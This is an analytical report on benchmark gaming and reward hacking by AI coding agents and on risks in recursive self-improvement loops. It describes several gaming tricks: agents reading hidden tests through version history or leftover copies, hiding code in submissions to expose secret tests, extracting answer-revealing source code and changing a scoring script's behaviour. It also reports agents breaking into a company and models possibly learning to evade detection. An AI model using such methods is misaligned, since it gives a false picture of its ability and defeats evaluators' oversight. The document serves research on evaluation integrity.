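Measuring the whole program can confirm a gain as well as expose a false one. *KernelShift* (2026) tests how well coding agents adapt kernels to new hardware. It put agent-written kernels into two language models and found that the models ran faster. Its tests of individual kernels used a single processor core, so they could miss effects that appear when several cores work at once.

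People disagree about what counts as gaming, although human review and language-model judges are often treated as the final authority on it. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from the data company Scale AI, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 3,810 passing attempts on five agent benchmarks. One language model labelled each pass as legitimate, undeserved, or undeserved because of gaming. The gaming label required evidence of a specific trick, of intent, and of a link to the score. A second model challenged the verdict, and a third settled any disagreement.

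Two of the researchers checked these judges by labelling 39 attempts by hand. They agreed on 31, and the judges matched all 31, but those were presumably the clearer cases. On the other eight, the same researcher was always stricter, so a judge's accuracy depends partly on whose standard is used.

Removing the opportunity to cheat avoids some of these arguments. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, found that simple changes to secure the environment cut gaming by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7%, without lowering the agents' success rate. These figures imply that the rate of gaming fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%.

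Blocking one known exploit may leave the same information accessible by another route. In a SWE-bench Pro task, an agent had opened protected material in the project's version history. Luo and colleagues blocked that route, and the agent's recorded commands no longer worked. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and an agent read it in one of seven attempts on the repaired task. After the researchers removed the copy, one further run passed legitimately and no agent accessed the protected material. Replaying the old exploit would not have revealed the second route, so a repair needs to be tested with new attempts by agents that are free to try something else.

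Securing a task can also make it much harder. In one task, agents had to reconstruct a digital model of an industrial robot, and three models had found an existing description online. After the researchers cut off internet access, each model made three new attempts, and only one of the nine succeeded. A low pass rate is a valid result for a benchmark, but it may leave a search loop with too few successful programs to guide it.

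### Is the gap a limit in principle?

Maier and colleagues argued in October 2025 that the gap between score and goal sets a limit that better engineering cannot remove. They start from the premise that nobody can completely write down what people want from a general-purpose AI system, because human preferences are vague, depend on context and sometimes contradict one another, so any score leaves something out.

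Training would add errors even if the score were perfect. The model may be unable to represent the best solution, its training data are only a sample, and the optimiser usually stops before it finds the best version. The harm from strong optimisation depends largely on whether these errors have heavier tails than true performance. Developers can't measure this without an exact statement of the goal, which they don't have, so they can't know in advance where further optimisation becomes harmful. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers should limit optimisation beforehand, by stopping early or restricting the model's capacity.

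Held-out tests alone don't answer this argument, since they are also finite proxies. A developer can add a test for every failure she has seen, but a stronger search may find one she hasn't. Using a system can also change the conditions the test was meant to represent. For example, a faster language model may attract people with different requests, so last year's test no longer covers what the model does. Maier and colleagues mention this feedback but leave it out of their main argument, which holds even when conditions stay the same.

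Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from economics. In their model, an agent divides limited effort among several qualities, and the evaluator measures only some of them. If the score influences the agent at all, the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured qualities.

Suppose a customer values a program's speed and readability equally, but the evaluator measures only speed. Suppose also that each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and that the agent gives equal weight to the evaluator's score and the customer's wishes. The agent will then spend 80% of its effort on speed and 20% on readability, although the customer would prefer an even split. The customer loses about 5% of the possible value. If the agent responded only to the score, it would ignore readability and the loss would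 be about 29%.

Wang and Huang add that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use. Any two tools can interact, so the number of qualities to check grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If half of all pairs interact, ten tools create about 32 qualities to check and 100 tools create about 2,600. An evaluation budget that grows only in proportion to the number of tools will cover a shrinking share of those qualities.

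The theorem proves that some loss is inevitable under these assumptions, but the loss can be small, as in the 5% example. The model also assumes that the evaluator measures some qualities separately and misses others completely. Timing a whole program, by contrast, captures every interaction between its parts that affects running time, without a separate test for each pair.

Some tasks fall outside both arguments because the score measures the whole goal. AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method either multiplies matrices correctly or doesn't, and the number of multiplications is what mathematicians wanted to reduce. Wang and Huang accept that the distortion they describe disappears when quality has only one dimension. They say this happens only in trivial tasks, but the matrix problem had stood since 1969 and is hard to call trivial.

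For kernels and schedulers, the goal is less exact, but fresh tests can come close to real use. Google could compare its scheduler's simulated results with measurements from its own data centres. If a kernel proves slow in use, an engineer can go back to the previous version, so it is acceptable to find the breaking point afterwards. Maier and colleagues' argument is strongest where the damage is irreversible, as they expect it to be with a general-purpose system that resists correction.

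The pessimistic conclusion is also premature. We don't know how common extreme errors are, and that uncertainty doesn't show that they dominate, although it does justify caution when a mistake would be permanent.

The limit therefore applies to some components much more than others. A kernel can have a nearly complete specification, while a research agent is scored on a sample of tasks meant to represent all the research it might do. Faster kernels could help train a more capable model even if no one has a comparable test of that model's judgement. The limit's importance for self-improvement depends on how much progress can come from components with complete specifications.

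### Do stronger systems game the score less?

Two results suggest that more capable systems cheat less, but neither measures a model's tendency to cheat. SpecBench (Zhao et al.) reports smaller gaps between visible and hidden test scores for stronger models, though a stronger model can have a smaller gap just because more of its code works. Over the AIDE² run, the share of kernel tests that counted as gamed fell from 55% to 32%. The agents in that run differed in their scaffolds, so the drop is weak evidence about what happens when the underlying model becomes stronger.

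Luo and colleagues looked for cheating directly and found both large increases and large decreases. The table gives their results for SWE-bench Pro. Each rate is the share of a model's passed tasks on which at least one passing attempt gamed the score.

| Developer | Model | Tasks with confirmed gaming | Passed tasks examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% | 49 |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% | 49 |
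| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% | 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 68% | 104 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 96 |

The latest models passed fewer tasks, and the rate counts only tasks that a model passed, but this explains only a small part of the fall. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 still had a rate of 67%.

Differences in opportunity are harder to rule out. Most of the decline came from agents no longer looking up solutions in version histories, but the researchers had not given every model the same access to those histories or to the internet. They therefore do not attribute the decline to better alignment (closer agreement between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions). The rates also depend on how many attempts each model made, because a task counts as gamed if even one attempt passes by gaming.

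METR (2026) encountered the same problem in June, when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model revealed the secret tests by hiding code in its trial submissions. In another, it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer.

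The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR had to rely on the long-term trend and on other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far beyond the state of the art. Even when evaluators catch gaming, they must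 repair the task and run new attempts to recover the lost information.

A model's training method may affect how often it games evaluations more than its general ability does. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in safety evaluation, cites gaming rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model tuned by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model to earn higher scores, so it could plausibly reinforce successful cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found more gaming in models trained this way. But comparing two related models can't isolate the cause, and *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer a general effect of model size from such rates.

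Task difficulty also affects whether a model cheats. According to *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models that never gamed its standard tasks did game harder versions, so a strong model may solve an old test honestly and still cheat on a task it finds difficult. Rates can also differ widely between sets of tasks. Luo and colleagues cite METR's earlier results for OpenAI's o3, which gamed 30.4% of its runs on RE-Bench but only 0.7% on HCAST, where agents could see less of how the scoring worked.

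GPT-6 Astra's zero is therefore encouraging but hard to interpret. METR had warned in June that a large drop in visible misbehaviour in future models could mean that the models had learned to avoid detection. After OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how they were scored.

These cases don't support a general rule that stronger systems game the score less, or that they game it more. Even a low rate of gaming is a problem for a search loop, because the selection rule will keep a candidate that games the score if it scores highest. If 1% of candidates do so, a run with 100 independent candidates has a 63% chance of producing at least one, and a run with 1,000 almost certainly will. A proposer that games the score less often helps, but the evaluator still has to reject the candidates that do.

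### Do errors compound over generations?

Each accepted change becomes the starting point for the next, so a mistake can outlast the round that produced it. Errors accumulate if every round adds new ones at the same rate, and compound if existing errors make later ones more likely, for example because a faulty agent writes worse changes or a faulty evaluator accepts bad ones.

Noise alone can make errors accumulate across rounds. Srikanth and colleagues explain that an agent's grade in AIDE² depends partly on luck in both loops, since the agent takes a different path on each run and the score of its final program is noisy. Suppose each grade has a standard error of 0.01, and a rewrite is truly 0.005 worse than the current agent. If the loop grades both once, the rewrite will get the higher grade 36% of the time. When that happens, the next round will edit the worse agent. Averaging four grades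 for each agent would lower that chance to 24%, but would require four times as much grading.

Suppose each accepted change introduces 0.05 hidden faults on average. If that rate stays constant, the expected number of faults after 50 changes is 2.5. If faults compound, with each existing fault raising the rate by another 0.05, the expected number is about 10. The difference is hard to detect at first. After seven changes, the number AIDE² accepted in its main run, the expected numbers are 0.35 and 0.41.

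How a real system develops depends partly on whether the evaluator stays outside the optimisation loop. An unchanging evaluator keeps its blind spots, but faults in the agents don't create new ones. If the loop also rewrites its evaluator, as the Red Queen Gödel Machine does, an early mistake can affect every later decision. The separation between agent and evaluator can also fail by accident, as it did when AIDE²'s final agent changed how a scoring script behaved.

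Selection can also remove errors. If a fault lowers the score, any later version without it has an advantage, and an archive lets the search return to an ancestor from before the fault appeared. These corrections work only for faults that the evaluator or another check can detect, and a trick that raises the score is more likely to spread.

Zhou and colleagues describe another reason some errors last. They distinguish changes to an agent's memory and tools, to its control logic, and to the parameters of its language model. Deeper changes tend to affect more decisions and are harder to trace or reverse. An engineer can delete a misleading note from an agent's memory, but she can't easily remove one bad lesson from a trained model. Waiting for more evidence before accepting a change reduces the risk of a lasting error, although it also delays the benefit if the change is good.

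Two of the concerns in Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) bear on whether anyone would correct errors, though he doesn't argue that errors compound. People might keep approving changes they no longer understand because an AI system argues that the changes are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail who may be reluctant to overrule an opaque program that has labelled the defendant "high-risk".

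Conitzer's other concern is about handing alignment research to AI as well. If people take no further part, their last contribution is choosing the initial combined system, which may or may not be aligned. A fault that the improving system and its checker share at that point could persist through every generation. He also thinks that researchers lack a clear framework for predicting what self-improvement would lead to, which makes it hard to say what the checker should look for.

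Very few measurements bear on these arguments. AIDE² showed gains on outside benchmarks after seven accepted rewrites, so any accumulated errors had not cancelled them. The ignition test, though inconclusive, showed no obvious decline when an improved agent took over the rewriting. Both tests measured overall performance, which can rise while hidden faults accumulate.

No one tracked a known fault from one generation to the next in any of the seven cases. Researchers could do so by planting the same small scoring error in half of a set of otherwise identical loops, then testing agents from each generation on outside tasks. If the gap between the two groups' results grew at a steady rate, the error would only be accumulating, but if it grew faster with each accepted change, that would be evidence of compounding.
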